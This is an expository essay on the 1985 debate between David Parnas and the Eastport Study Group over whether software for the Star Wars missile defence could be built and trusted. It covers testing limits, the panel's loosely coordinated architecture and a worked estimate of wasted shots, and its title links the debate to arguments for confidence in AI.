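# Official replies to the claim that Star Wars software could never be trusted, and similar arguments for confidence in AI

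## The missile defence programme and the case against its software

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a 1980s United States research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles in flight. It followed a speech by President Ronald Reagan on 23 March 1983. Critics nicknamed it Star Wars because many of the proposed sensors and weapons would orbit the Earth. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), an office in the Pentagon, ran the programme.

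One long dispute about SDI was over whether its software could be trusted. Computer programs would have to coordinate satellites, radars and interceptors during an attack, and nobody could test those programs in a nuclear war beforehand. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas left a Pentagon advisory panel and argued that nobody would ever have good grounds to trust them. The rest of the panel and SDIO disagreed. Some of their reasons resemble arguments now made for confidence in AI systems, such as the argument that developers can release a system in steps and learn from each one.

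### What Reagan asked for

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) called on the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to find a way of making them "impotent and obsolete". Until then the United States had relied on deterrence, the threat to strike back after an attack. Reagan wanted to keep Americans and their allies safe without that threat, by destroying missiles before they arrived. He admitted that the work would probably take decades and promised to keep the nuclear deterrent in the meantime.

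It remained unclear how good the defence had to be. A White House pamphlet of January 1985, quoted in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), gave the purpose as strengthening deterrence. A defence that let some missiles through could still do that by making a Soviet planner unsure of success. Parnas judged the programme by Reagan's original words. In a 1990 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams traced part of the confusion over software to these two readings of the goal. They call for very different amounts of confidence, because a country that gives up retaliation has nothing to fall back on if the defence fails.

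### Three chances to intercept a missile

After the speech, Reagan ordered a technical study, and James Fletcher led its team of more than 50 scientists and engineers. Volume V of their report, on battle management, became the starting point for most later work on the software. The Department of Defense published the team's unclassified summary as *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984).

A long-range missile offers a defender three main periods in which to hit it. During the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, the rocket engines are burning. The missile is then bright, large and fragile, and it still carries all its warheads. When the engines stop, it releases a small vehicle known as a bus, which sends perhaps ten warheads onto slightly different paths, possibly with decoys among them. (The Fletcher team counted this release as a separate, post-boost phase.)

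In the midcourse phase that follows, warheads and decoys coast above the atmosphere for 20 to 30 minutes. A light decoy and a heavy warhead can look alike there, so the defence has many more objects to sort. In the terminal phase they re-enter the atmosphere and air drag separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but the defender may have as little as 40 seconds left. Missiles launched from submarines can have almost no midcourse phase.

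Early interception is therefore very valuable. The Fletcher team expected that a future booster might carry tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so one hit during boost could leave a hundred or more fewer objects for the later layers to deal with. Early interception is also hard to achieve. The Eastport Study Group assumed orbiting weapons with a range of about 2,000 km, each covering 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If every missile were launched from one place, only 2.5 percent of the weapons could fire at them during boost.

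The Fletcher team proposed building the defence in several layers. If each of three layers lets through 10 percent of what reaches it, the overall leakage is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. The team thought three such layers would probably cost less than one layer that stopped 99.9 percent. The largest attack it considered had more than 3,000 missiles and over 30,000 warheads, so 0.1 percent leakage would let through about 30 warheads. The 0.1 percent figure also holds only if each layer still lets through just 10 percent whatever went wrong in the layer before. A fault in software shared by all the layers could raise all three leakage rates at once.

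### What the software had to do

Battle management means coordinating the defence during an attack: collecting sensor data, monitoring which weapons are available, assigning them to targets and reporting to commanders. Battle management software handles these tasks. The program inside a single sensor or interceptor is separate and might only aim a telescope or steer a rocket.

In an attack, the software would first have to give warning and work out where the missiles came from and where they were probably going. It would then compute their paths, separate warheads from decoys, and assign each target a sensor and a weapon. After each shot, it would have to check whether the target had been destroyed and, if not, assign another weapon. Data on each object would pass from the boost layer to the midcourse layer and then to the terminal layer. Adams estimated that the software could face thousands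 of missiles, ten times as many warheads and a hundred times as many decoys, and would have to deal with them all in a flight time of about 30 minutes.

The Fletcher team expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware. Its summary put the size on the order of 10 million lines of code, which would have to run "reliably, safely, and predictably". The Navy's Aegis ship combat software had about 2 million instructions, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study for the US Congress. Adams reported later, higher estimates for SDI of 20 million lines and of more than 40 million. Volume V's first conclusion was that the task would be far more complex and difficult than any software work yet done for civil or military systems. The team was still optimistic about the programme as a whole, but it listed tools for developing battle management software among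 the problems that would probably need ten to twenty years of research.

### Parnas joins the panel and resigns

In May 1985 SDIO asked Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which was to identify the computer science problems that stood in the way of a working defence. Mohr (1985) reported in the *New York Times* article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that SDIO paid the panel's nine members $1,000 a day.

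Parnas was an unlikely opponent. He was a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada and a consultant to the US Navy, with a secret clearance. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, including the A-7 attack plane. He told Mohr that he reached his view after the panel's first meeting and some thought about the problem. He resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. *American Scientist* published them, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, reprinted them that December.

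In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) said that he had never objected to defence work as such and that his conclusions rested on features peculiar to SDI. He also wrote that no one on the panel had built actual battle management software and that every member stood to profit if the programme continued. In a later interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) said he had felt that the public was being misled. These charges concern motive, and the technical case does not depend on them.

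### The six premises

The core of that case is a list of six characteristics of the proposed system, each with a consequence for the software.

1. The defender cannot know the targets and decoys in advance. Programmers must make assumptions about enemy missiles when they choose how to recognise an object, how often to measure it and how to filter out noise. An enemy who changes those characteristics on the day of battle can turn the assumptions into subtle but fatal errors.

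2. Nobody can predict which hardware will survive. The attacker may destroy computers and jam the links between them. Parnas had seen software cope with damaged equipment only where past experience showed which failures to expect, where failures were rare and independent of one another, where there was capacity to spare, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions.

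3. No realistic test is possible before the system is needed. Even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft goes through ground tests and then flight tests that closely imitate battle, and errors still turn up in combat. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into service without extensive testing under realistic conditions.

4. There is no time for repairs during the battle. Other military software becomes reliable partly because people fix it in the field. Parnas described programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A war of about half an hour leaves no room for that.

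5. The computing has hard deadlines. A result that arrives after the warhead has passed is useless. Engineers usually guarantee such deadlines by working out the heaviest possible load and building a schedule for it into the program. Here the load depends on what the enemy launches, so nobody can state the worst case with confidence.

6. The components will change independently. The system would join many kinds of sensor and weapon, most with large programs of their own, and different groups would go on modifying them for years after deployment. Difficulty grows with the size of a system and with the number of connections between its parts, and it grows further when those connections keep changing.

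The premises about unknown targets, deadlines and changing components are reasons to expect serious errors. Damage to the hardware makes it harder for the system to keep working despite those errors. The lack of tests and of time for repairs takes away the means by which programmers normally find and fix them. Parnas relied most on the inability to test the system, which he named in his summary along with the extreme demands on it.

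### Too many states and no continuity

The six premises rest on a more general argument about why software is less reliable than bridges or radios. That argument is based on two ways engineers learn that a design works.

One way to cover untested cases is to rely on continuity. In a system described by continuous mathematics, a small change in the input produces a correspondingly small change in the output. An engineer who knows how far a beam bends under 10 tonnes and 11 tonnes also knows roughly how far it will bend under 10.5. A few measurements and the mathematics cover all the cases in between, provided the parts stay within their normal operating range.

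The other way to gain confidence in a system is to test it in every possible state. A state is the complete set of values the system holds at one moment. A simple electrical switching circuit has few enough states for an engineer to check each one. Computer hardware has a great many, but manufacturers build most of it from copies of small circuits, each of which they can test exhaustively.

Parnas argued that the parts of a program are mostly different from one another, so testing one does not show that the others work, and that a program has far too many states to test every one. If a program's behaviour depends on only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

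Software that passes tests on either side of a case can also fail in the case between them. If a program treats objects above a certain speed as warheads and slower ones as debris, a tiny difference in measured speed can decide whether a weapon fires. One wrong character in the code can matter as much. Parnas thought this difference from other engineering was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

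He did not think this made software useless. He wrote that people get by because they program by trial and error. Programmers expect their first version to be wrong and spend at least as long testing and correcting it as writing it. Companies release a program when new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy the managers, and users learn to avoid the errors that remain. The premises about testing and repair matter because, on this account, ordinary software earns trust through both.

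### The remedies Parnas rejected

Several of the essays discuss methods that might have rescued SDI. Parnas favoured dividing programs into small modules with precisely specified connections, and had spent years showing the Navy how to do it. That demonstration project began in 1977, was expected to take two to four years, and was still running in 1985. The methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and they worked best for people who had built a similar system before, which nobody working on SDI had done.

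A mathematical proof can cover every state of a program at once, but the proofs Parnas had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do, and nobody could write a specification for SDI that they had reason to believe was right. Without such a specification, automatic programming, in which a computer generates the program from the specification, would not work either.

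Parnas was equally doubtful about the artificial intelligence of the day. Much of it consisted of rules that programmers collected from human experts, adding a new rule whenever the old ones failed. He found the behaviour of such programs poorly understood and hard to predict, and trusted them even less than badly structured conventional programs. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

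### A conclusion about trust

Parnas's six premises support the conclusion that nobody could trust the software, even if it were built. If the country built the system, he wrote, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." He told Mohr that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". Some of his other sentences sound like a broader claim, that nobody could write the software at all. He said that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change this.

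On this view, the programmers might finish all 10 million lines and the program might even work, but nobody could know beforehand that it would. That would be enough to defeat Reagan's purpose, because a government that cannot tell whether its defence would work has to keep its own missiles and go on fearing the enemy's.

The missing quality was trustworthiness, which means justified confidence that the chance of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. The Office of Technology Assessment counted a failure as catastrophic if performance fell to a tenth or less of what designers expected, a threshold it called arbitrary. By that standard, a system meant to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer. A program with thousands of misspelled messages may still deserve trust, because trustworthiness depends on how serious the errors are and not just on how many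 there are. A single error that halts all tracking under heavy load may be enough to make a program untrustworthy. Both sides agreed that the SDI software would contain errors, but they disagreed about whether anyone could have good reason to believe, before the first battle, that none of those errors would be catastrophic.

The main replies to Parnas came from SDIO and from the panel he had left, which became known as the Eastport Study Group. Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California chaired the panel, whose members came from universities, industry and government. In December 1985 it reported that the software could be built if designers shaped the whole defence around it. Commander James Offutt answered Parnas for SDIO in the press, and Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as a comparable system that already worked.

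## What the Eastport panel and the Pentagon claimed

The Eastport Study Group answered in December 1985 with a report of about 70 pages. The panel concluded that the computers and battle management software for a missile defence were within the reach of "technologies that could be developed within the next several years". In the next sentence it called battle management the paramount problem of strategic defence, because of the software's complexity and the need to test, simulate and keep changing it.

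The panel qualified this conclusion by saying that the feasibility of the software was "very sensitive to the choice of system architecture", meaning how the defence's work is divided among satellites, weapons and computers and what information each part needs about the others. This choice mattered much more than the choice of programming method. Military buyers usually designed the weapons and sensors first and added the controlling software afterwards, which the panel, following the Fletcher report, called the appliqué approach. The panel warned that this approach might make reliable software for SDI unobtainable at any cost.

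In its chapter on software, the panel wrote that "it is possible to build a trustworthy strategic defense system", which directly contradicts Parnas. The panel recommended choosing simple designs even where they were less than optimal, decentralizing the defence so that tests of a small part would give some evidence about the whole, and building the same function in several different ways so that one error would not recur in every version.

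The panel had no design that met its own condition. It said that its software chapter was not a design document and that a great deal of work remained before anyone could choose an architecture. It based its claim that suitable architectures existed on a preliminary analysis, some small simulations and what it called its "firm conviction". It also listed questions that simulation would have to answer before a decision to deploy, including whether anyone could design, build and test battle management software that was reliable enough. The confident sentence in the summary is therefore best read as an expert forecast of how the research would turn out.

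### The members and their work

The report lists eight panel members. Four were academics: Cohen, Richard Lipton of Princeton, Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology and Alan Smith of Berkeley. Richard Lau and David Mizell came from the Office of Naval Research. Bijoy Chatterjee worked for the company ESL, and William MacLaren, a retired Air Force major general, worked for V. Gerber Associates.

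The panel's members met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and talked with SDIO's managers, its contractors and outside software engineers. Between meetings they read, ran small computer simulations and visited contractors. Everything the full panel discussed was unclassified. In their report, they thanked Parnas and four other computer scientists by name.

### What the panel conceded

Much of the report reads like agreement with Parnas. The panel accepted that software of this size would contain errors, as every useful complex system does, and asked how designers could keep the errors few and then tolerate the rest. It separated errors that would disable the system from errors that would not. Faults in the Space Shuttle's software had delayed launches, it noted, but none had ever appeared in the critical code for ascent and descent. (The Shuttle had by then flown many real missions, however,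 and a missile defence would have no equivalent before its first battle.)

The panel also did not expect a breakthrough in programming. It thought that planning on 10 million lines of error-free code was unrealistic. It did not expect automatic programming, mathematical proof or artificial intelligence to be enough by themselves, and Parnas had already rejected all three as remedies. It also complained that many of the Pentagon's biggest software contractors were "literally decades behind the state of the art", and asked whether they would use better methods even if someone invented them.

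The panel was harshest about the designs that SDIO had already paid for. Contractors had done ten architecture studies earlier in 1985, and SDIO told the panel that the ones it saw were representative. These followed the example in the Fletcher report very closely, although the Fletcher team had warned that it was not a design manual. The contractors expected battle management to take less than five percent of the total cost and thought they could add it quickly at the end. Like Parnas, the panel judged that these designs were not feasible. It said that they demanded excessively sophisticated software and that nobody could test them adequately, and it extended this judgment to the Fletcher team's own model.

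The panel also found that existing communication technology could not support the defence and that existing security systems were unsuitable for it. The military had not yet worked out what it required the system to do. Parnas had treated the lack of a reliable specification as a fundamental obstacle, but the panel hoped to discover the specification by trial. It wanted SDIO to fund several prototypes, each starting at about 25 person-years of work, and to be willing to throw some of them away.

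In perhaps its most damaging concession, the panel said it knew of no law or formula that could predict whether a large software project would succeed. It wrote that predictions were fairly accurate only when they came from people who had already built something quite similar. Nobody had built anything similar to SDI, so by this test the panel's forecast was weak. The test also weakens Parnas's forecast that 20 more years of research would not help, though it does less to weaken his claim that nobody could know beforehand whether the system worked.

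The panel accepted that SDIO would have to choose among architectures partly on qualitative judgment, but worried that this judgment would carry too little weight in practice. Engineers who want to save money with cleverer software can give a dollar figure, while programmers who think the software will be too complicated usually cannot. The panel therefore urged SDIO to adopt in advance a policy of always preferring the simplest software design.

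### The premise the panel rejected

The panel disagreed with Parnas about where the difficulty came from. In the Fletcher team's model, the software tracked every object and shared this information across the whole defence. The panel thought that much of the complexity came from this kind of design, and that SDI did not have to adopt it. Since nobody had yet chosen the sensors, the weapons or the links between them, designers could give up some efficiency to get a program that people could write and test.

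Lipton defended this position in a debate at Stanford University on 19 December 1985. Dave Caulkins, a member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, described the debate in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic newsletter. By his account, Lipton doubted that the Fletcher system could work and agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of it. Lipton proposed having no central management system and letting each armed satellite act for itself, with at most advice from the others. Parnas replied that the satellites would still form a system and that somebody would have to deal with it as one. He also thought the problem was so hard that the defence would need all the information it could gather, so the satellites would have to interact.

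He had made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier. Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, reported him as saying that his criticisms applied to both centralized and decentralized designs. This is right for some of his six premises and doubtful for others. A looser architecture can reduce the number of connections between parts that keep changing and make each part easier to test. But programmers would still not know in advance what Soviet decoys would look like, and they would have no real attack to practise on.

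The panel expected a decentralized defence to survive battle damage better than a centralized one. But it also listed how far designers should consider attacks on the defence itself among the questions beyond its expertise. Parnas had made such attacks one of his main reasons for distrust.

### How SDIO used the report

SDIO first replied that Parnas had misunderstood what stage the programme had reached. Commander Offutt, the official to whom Parnas had addressed his resignation, told The New York Times (1985) that SDI was a research programme and that SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to look for new methods. He was also convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic testing. The point about research is a fair reply to anyone who thought the Pentagon was already building the system, but it does not address Parnas's argument, which was about the finished software.

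In February 1986 an SDIO memorandum presented the panel's conclusion, including its warning that battle management was the paramount problem, as the essence of the report. SDIO said this agreed with its own view that battle management was potentially the "long pole in the tent", the part most likely to hold up everything else. The memorandum also repeated the panel's rejection of the appliqué approach and its advice to develop the architecture and battle management together. SDIO thus endorsed both the panel's optimistic forecast and its severe criticism of the studies SDIO had commissioned.

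SDIO had begun to move in this direction before the memorandum. Major Simon Worden, science adviser to SDIO's director, said at the Stanford debate that the office now thought battle management was possible if each element of the defence was independent.

### A trusted shield or an unsure attacker

Whether the software was good enough depended on what the defence was for. Parnas held it to Reagan's goal of a shield that could replace retaliation, while the panel used a lower standard. The panel did not expect the first deployments, in the 1990s, to be "near-perfect", but thought they would help by stopping enough warheads to make a Soviet planner less certain. It thought a system built between 2000 and 2010 could be effective enough that no planner could be reasonably assured of a successful attack, and that the United States would then no longer have to depend solely on its offensive weapons.

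These standards are far apart. Suppose a Soviet planner aims two warheads at each of 1,000 American missile silos, the defence stops half of all warheads at random, and every warhead that gets through destroys its silo. Each silo then has a one in four chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.5), so about 250 survive, and the planner cannot know which. That may well be enough to deter a first strike. But if 30,000 warheads were sent, the same defence would let 15,000 through and would be nearly worthless for protecting cities.

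A defence can also make an attacker unsure even if its owner does not trust it, because the attacker only has to believe that it might work. Parnas partly accepted this at Stanford. He said that while the United States went on relying on its offensive weapons, its opponents would have to assume that the defence worked. He expected their decisions to be bad for the United States. Building more missiles would be an obvious example.

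I think the lower standard works for an early, partial defence and gets harder to maintain after that.

The panel expected American offensive forces to shrink as the defence grew. Each cut would make the country more dependent on the defence, until the country needed the kind of confidence that Parnas said nobody could have.

Official statements left open how complete the defence had to be. In the introduction to its March 1986 report to Congress, the Department of Defense (1986) said the ultimate goal was to eliminate the threat from nuclear ballistic missiles. It also described advanced defences as a new way to deter war, and kept the option of a limited defence as an early response to threatening Soviet deployments.

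At Stanford, Worden listed five tests that a system would have to pass before deployment:

- It must be stable in a crisis.
- It must lead to fewer nuclear weapons and less tension over them.
- Destroying a warhead must cost less than any reasonable Soviet countermeasure.
- It must keep working when components fail.
- It must survive a direct attack.

In Caulkins's account, none of these tests sets what share of warheads the defence must stop, or how sure anyone must be beforehand that it will stop that share.

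### "How good is good enough?"

Parnas opposed Cohen and Buchsbaum on 3 December 1985 at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on nuclear forces. The committee's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986) records the subcommittee's five days of hearings that autumn. According to Gordon, Parnas repeated his warnings about testing and catastrophic failure. Cohen said that he expected no software breakthroughs but that programmers could still produce software to do the job.

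Buchsbaum objected that some critics wanted perfect software even though a large system could compensate for errors. Parnas was not asking for perfection. Adams reported that Parnas told the senators engineers could build reliable software if they knew all the requirements and could control and predict its behaviour. For SDI, Parnas said, Soviet strategy and tactics would determine the requirements.

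Frederick Brooks of the University of North Carolina gave the programme its strongest support. He had written *The Mythical Man-Month*, a well-known book on managing large software projects, which the Eastport panel's report quoted. He told the subcommittee, "I see no reason why we could not build" the software SDI requires with the software engineering of the day. The panel's summary, by contrast, had allowed several years for the technology to develop.

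Brooks also asked, "How good is good enough?" Adams gave the example of an attack by 10,000 missiles, in which a 99.9 percent effective defence would miss ten. Nobody can check Brooks's own statement about whether programmers could build the software SDI requires until somebody has said how well that software has to perform.

Parnas replied in February 1987 in a letter to the magazine *Computer*, printed under the title *Parnas: SDI "Red Herrings" Miss the Boat*. For the system to be good enough, he wrote, "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it is", and we have to know that it will not fail catastrophically. This standard does not require the system to stop any particular percentage of warheads. A government could plan around a defence that it knew would stop 60 percent, but not around one that might stop 99 percent or might stop none. His argument therefore also counts against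 a modest defence if the government means to rely on it, though it has less force if the only aim is to worry a Soviet planner.

In the same letter Parnas dismissed arguments based on counting errors. Three months earlier, Ware Myers had published an article in *Computer* on whether SDI software could ever be free of errors. One of its projections was that a million-line program would take about seven and a half years to reach 99.9 percent reliability. Parnas called error statistics "excellent diversions". He asked instead whether the software would work acceptably when customers first used it, and whether programmers could find every serious error before then. He wrote that the answer to both questions was no, even on much simpler projects.

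Charles Zraket, the president of the Mitre Corporation, was more cautious. He wrote in 1987 that nobody could reach a conclusive judgment on the software's reliability without much more research and a long development effort on a specific architecture. This counts against the panel's forecast, which came before any such architecture existed, but it counts against Parnas's argument only to the extent that a good architecture could have answered its premises.

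### The letters in *Science*

The dispute over standards came up again in 1986, after *Science* published an article by Mitchell Waldrop. Herbert Lin, who had published two articles on the difficulty of SDI software, and Parnas (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, both responded in the journal. Lin was concerned about deterrence as the primary goal of the defence.

Cohen and Seitz (1986), replying under the same title, said that Lin and Parnas were each pursuing "his own crusade" and not responding to the article or to the panel's report. They pointed out that the word "deterrence" appeared only three times in that report, once in a quotation from the White House and twice about offensive weapons. They wrote that the panel had dealt with technical and management questions and that its charter did not include proposing national policy.

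They were right that the choice of goal belonged to the government. But the number of times the word "deterrence" appears does not settle Lin's point. In its introduction, the panel measures success by how uncertain a Soviet planner would be, which is a standard of deterrence. The panel also needed some standard to call the software feasible at all.

### Money and motives

Parnas believed that money had influenced the advice SDIO received. In his 1987 interview, he said that the officers at SDIO saw their job as getting more funds and left it to higher authorities to decide what was best for peace and security. Scientists who knew that the system Reagan had described was not real told Parnas that the programme was good for their laboratories. Old friends wrote to him suggesting that any way of getting more research money was legitimate.

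The Pentagon asked Congress for $4.8 billion for SDI for the 1987 financial year. By comparison, a panel member paid $1,000 for each of the 17 days of meetings would have earned $17,000. Future research money was probably the more important interest. The panel recommended that SDIO pay for several prototypes, a long list of research topics in computer science and a standing panel of scientific advisers, and people like its own members were obvious candidates for such work.

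At the Senate hearing, Cohen said that many critics stressed software because progress in sensors and other technology had undercut their other technical arguments. The history of the debate gives some reason to doubt this. R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?* reports a talk in which the historian Rebecca Slayton compared the SDI debate with the late-1960s debate over missile defence. Computer professionals spoke out against the proposals both times, so their opposition was older than the advances Cohen had in mind.

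Some scientists went further over funding than Parnas had when he left the panel, and organised a boycott of Star Wars, which was by then a rapidly growing research programme rather than a working weapon. Slayton's *Discursive Choices* examines how they moved between scientific and political argument in organising it.

The panel did take contractor bias seriously. It advised SDIO to hire technical experts independent of the major contractors, and to assign a second contract to check the results of each one. Its report is also some evidence against the simplest version of Parnas's charge, since a panel that only wanted to please its sponsor would be unlikely to tell SDIO that the designs it had bought were not feasible. The members may still have been too hopeful about research in their own field.

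## Making the software manageable by loosening coordination

The Eastport Study Group proposed simplifying the software through loose coordination, in which each part of the defence would act mostly on local information and use shared information when available. The panel expected this to require some extra weapons but to remove much of the hardest programming.

### Starting with the software

The panel objected to the order in which the appliqué approach made decisions. If a contractor chooses the weapons, the sensors and their orbits first, those choices determine how much information the satellites must exchange, and the programmers have to work within that constraint. The panel wanted SDIO to develop command, control and communications first and then add the weapons and most of the sensors, which the panel compared to "peripherals", the devices that plug into a computer.

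The panel granted that software would be pointless if the United States could not build sensors to find the targets and weapons to destroy them, but the sensors and weapons would be just as pointless without software to control them. The panel therefore proposed judging every architecture on its performance, its cost and its testability, which is how confidently engineers could determine how well the deployed system would perform.

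The Fletcher team had already asked how well a defence could assign weapons to targets using only local data. It expected such methods to be simpler and to let satellites share less data. The panel faulted the contractors for not following this up. It also worried that SDIO's organisation might encourage the mistake, because SDIO managed architecture and battle management separately. It quoted Brooks on Conway's law, a saying among programmers that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication.

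One difficulty with starting from the software was that nobody yet knew which weapons would work. Snyder (1986), in *The Role of System Architecture in the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a student paper at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed that the architecture was the most critical element, and thought it mattered more when the components were less certain. But he added that designers had to let the most promising technologies influence the architecture. For example, lasers and rockets differ in how soon a satellite can detect whether they have hit anything, which affects how much information the satellites need to exchange. The panel's firmest advice was to develop the architecture and the battle management together, which allows for this influence better than its suggestion that the weapons come last.

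### The defence as a "single organism"

In September 1985 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* wrote that a Star Wars defence would have to respond "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of separate actions on a schedule timed in milliseconds. The panel quoted this sentence and rejected it, pointing out that an army does not coordinate each soldier's actions through the commander-in-chief.

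The Fletcher team's model, with its shared file of tracks, came close to the magazine's picture. Different satellites hold copies of such a file, and the copies have to agree. If one satellite's copy lists a missile as destroyed and another's lists it as still flying, the two satellites will act on conflicting information. Keeping the copies in agreement is hard when thousands of objects are moving and the links between satellites may fail.

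Computer scientists recognised at once the conflict between keeping data consistent and distributing it. At a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), some of the audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, mentioned that planners envisaged "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide to teaching the debate, explained that the two demands contradict each other at some level.

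The panel's solution was to give up consistency across the whole defence. A bank cannot do this because it has to record every transaction in order, and losing even a small one can make the accounts wrong from then on. A missile defence can tolerate some lost data. If radiation from a nuclear explosion wipes a satellite's memory, the satellite can build a new picture from its next sensor readings while its neighbours keep working. If two satellites hold conflicting data for a few seconds, they may waste a shot, but the conflict need not spread or last.

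### Battle groups and levels of command

The Eastport Study Group preferred a design in which the defence forms a tree, with the command authority at the root and the sensors and weapons at the ends of the branches. Information becomes more condensed as it moves toward the root. A sensor turns an image into a few measurements, a group of satellites turns many measurements into a summary of the local attack, and commanders receive an overall assessment. Orders become more detailed as they travel back out along the branches. Extra links between neighbouring branches would keep information moving if one connection failed.

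In the middle of the tree are the battle groups, each made up of sensor and weapon satellites that are near one another at the time. Satellites in different orbits drift apart, so the membership of each group changes as they move and as some of them break down. The panel divided the work roughly as follows:

- Each sensor or weapon aims itself and processes its own signals, but has no part in coordinating other satellites.
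- Close to the ends of the branches, neighbouring satellites combine their views of the same missile to get a more accurate track.
- At the middle levels, the software separates warheads from decoys and shares out the targets, so that two weapons do not fire at one missile while another gets through.
- Near the root, it sets priorities among the warheads in midcourse, so that too many do not arrive over one area and overwhelm the terminal defence there.
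- At the root, commanders make the decisions about war, including whether to fire at all.

Battle groups would act independently but would still need permission to open fire. The panel thought designers could make this permission as hard to get for one group as for the whole defence, and that commanders might choose to arm only some groups, to match the size of the attack.

This division of work depends on the rule that satellites can take more time to coordinate the farther apart they are, because targets move much more slowly than radio signals. An object at orbital speed moves only about 1 metre while a signal travels 40 km. Within a battle group a few hundred kilometres across, the software might update its tracks every 10 milliseconds or so, in which time a warhead moves about 75 metres. A picture of the whole attack has to combine reports from a much larger area, and the panel did not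 expect the software to update it more than about once a second, in which time a warhead moves about 7.5 km. An error of that size would ruin an interceptor's aim, but it hardly matters to a commander who wants to know where the attack is coming from.

The rule concerns the time available, not the amount of work. Coordination can be slower in midcourse than in boost, but it involves more satellites, more targets and more complicated calculations.

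### The price in extra shots

Loosely coordinated satellites will sometimes waste shots by firing at the same missile. The panel studied an extreme case in which each satellite chose its boost-phase targets independently, using only local sensor data. A preliminary analysis and some simulations indicated that this defence would need only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated one to destroy the same number of missiles. The panel thought that simpler software, which engineers could test more easily, was worth the extra shots.

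Looser coordination would still be expensive, because sensors and weapons dominated the expected cost of the defence. For launches from an area of 1,000 by 2,000 km, the panel estimated that only about 10 percent of the orbiting weapons would be in position to fire during the boost phase, so each extra shot in that phase would require about ten extra weapons in orbit. The panel still warned SDIO against using cleverer programs to save hardware, because the country could end up with a cheaper system "that simply does not work".

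The 20 percent figure was also applied to more than the panel had studied. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a defence of the programme from a conservative research institute, applied it to a completely decentralized defence, in which nobody coordinated the weapons. The panel itself had moved toward this broader claim when it concluded that loose coordination would reduce performance only slightly in any phase.

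The panel's own remarks on the midcourse phase favor closer coordination. It thought that setting priorities among targets across a wide area could substantially reduce the number of warheads getting through, and that this was worth including even if it took a great deal of computing and communication. The panel also admitted that engineers could not easily test this coordination directly and would have to rely on simulation.

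### Checking the 20 percent figure

The panel reported the result without saying how many missiles it had simulated or what share of them the defence destroyed. The following calculation, which is not the panel's model, illustrates why that share matters a great deal.

Suppose that an attacker launches N missiles, that every shot kills, and that each satellite picks its target at random from all N, including missiles that another satellite has already hit. The chance that a given missile escapes one shot is 1 − 1/N. After S shots its chance of surviving is (1 − 1/N)^S, which is close to e^(−S/N) when N is large. To destroy a fraction f of the missiles, the defence therefore needs about −N ln(1 − f) shots. A perfectly coordinated defence wastes nothing and needs fN. The ratio between the two is −ln(1 − f)/f. For an attack with 1,000 missiles, this gives:

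| Share of missiles destroyed | Shots with perfect coordination | Shots with random choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 357 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 500 | 693 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 900 | 2,303 | 2.56 |

In this model, the penalty is about 20 percent when the defence stops only 30 percent of the missiles. When it stops 90 percent, most of the random shots go to missiles that another satellite has already destroyed.

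Satellites could do much better than this if they could see earlier kills. Suppose they fire in rounds, observe the results of each round, and then choose at random among the missiles still flying. If each round destroys 30 percent of those missiles, the ratio is 1.19 in every round and therefore for the whole battle. Seven rounds would destroy about 92 percent of the original 1,000 missiles with about 1,090 shots, compared with about 920 under perfect coordination. The satellites would not have to exchange messages, provided each had a clear view of the results.

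But there may not be time for seven rounds. The boost phase lasts only several minutes, and the panel expected early deployments to use rockets or other projectiles. At an assumed speed of 10 km per second, a projectile takes more than three minutes to cover 2,000 km, the panel's figure for a weapon's range. A satellite firing from that distance might have time for one round, or perhaps two.

Poor aim also narrows the gap between coordinated and random fire. If each shot has only a 50 percent chance of killing and nobody can see the results in time, even a perfectly coordinated defence has to fire several shots at each missile. Destroying 90 percent of 1,000 missiles then takes about 3,400 coordinated shots or about 4,600 random ones, a ratio of only 1.35.

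The panel's figure is plausible, but it depends on the weapons, the time available and how much of the attack the defence has to stop. A defence good enough to replace retaliation would have to stop nearly the whole attack, and the penalty in that case could be anywhere from modest to ruinous.

### Simple programs that tolerate errors

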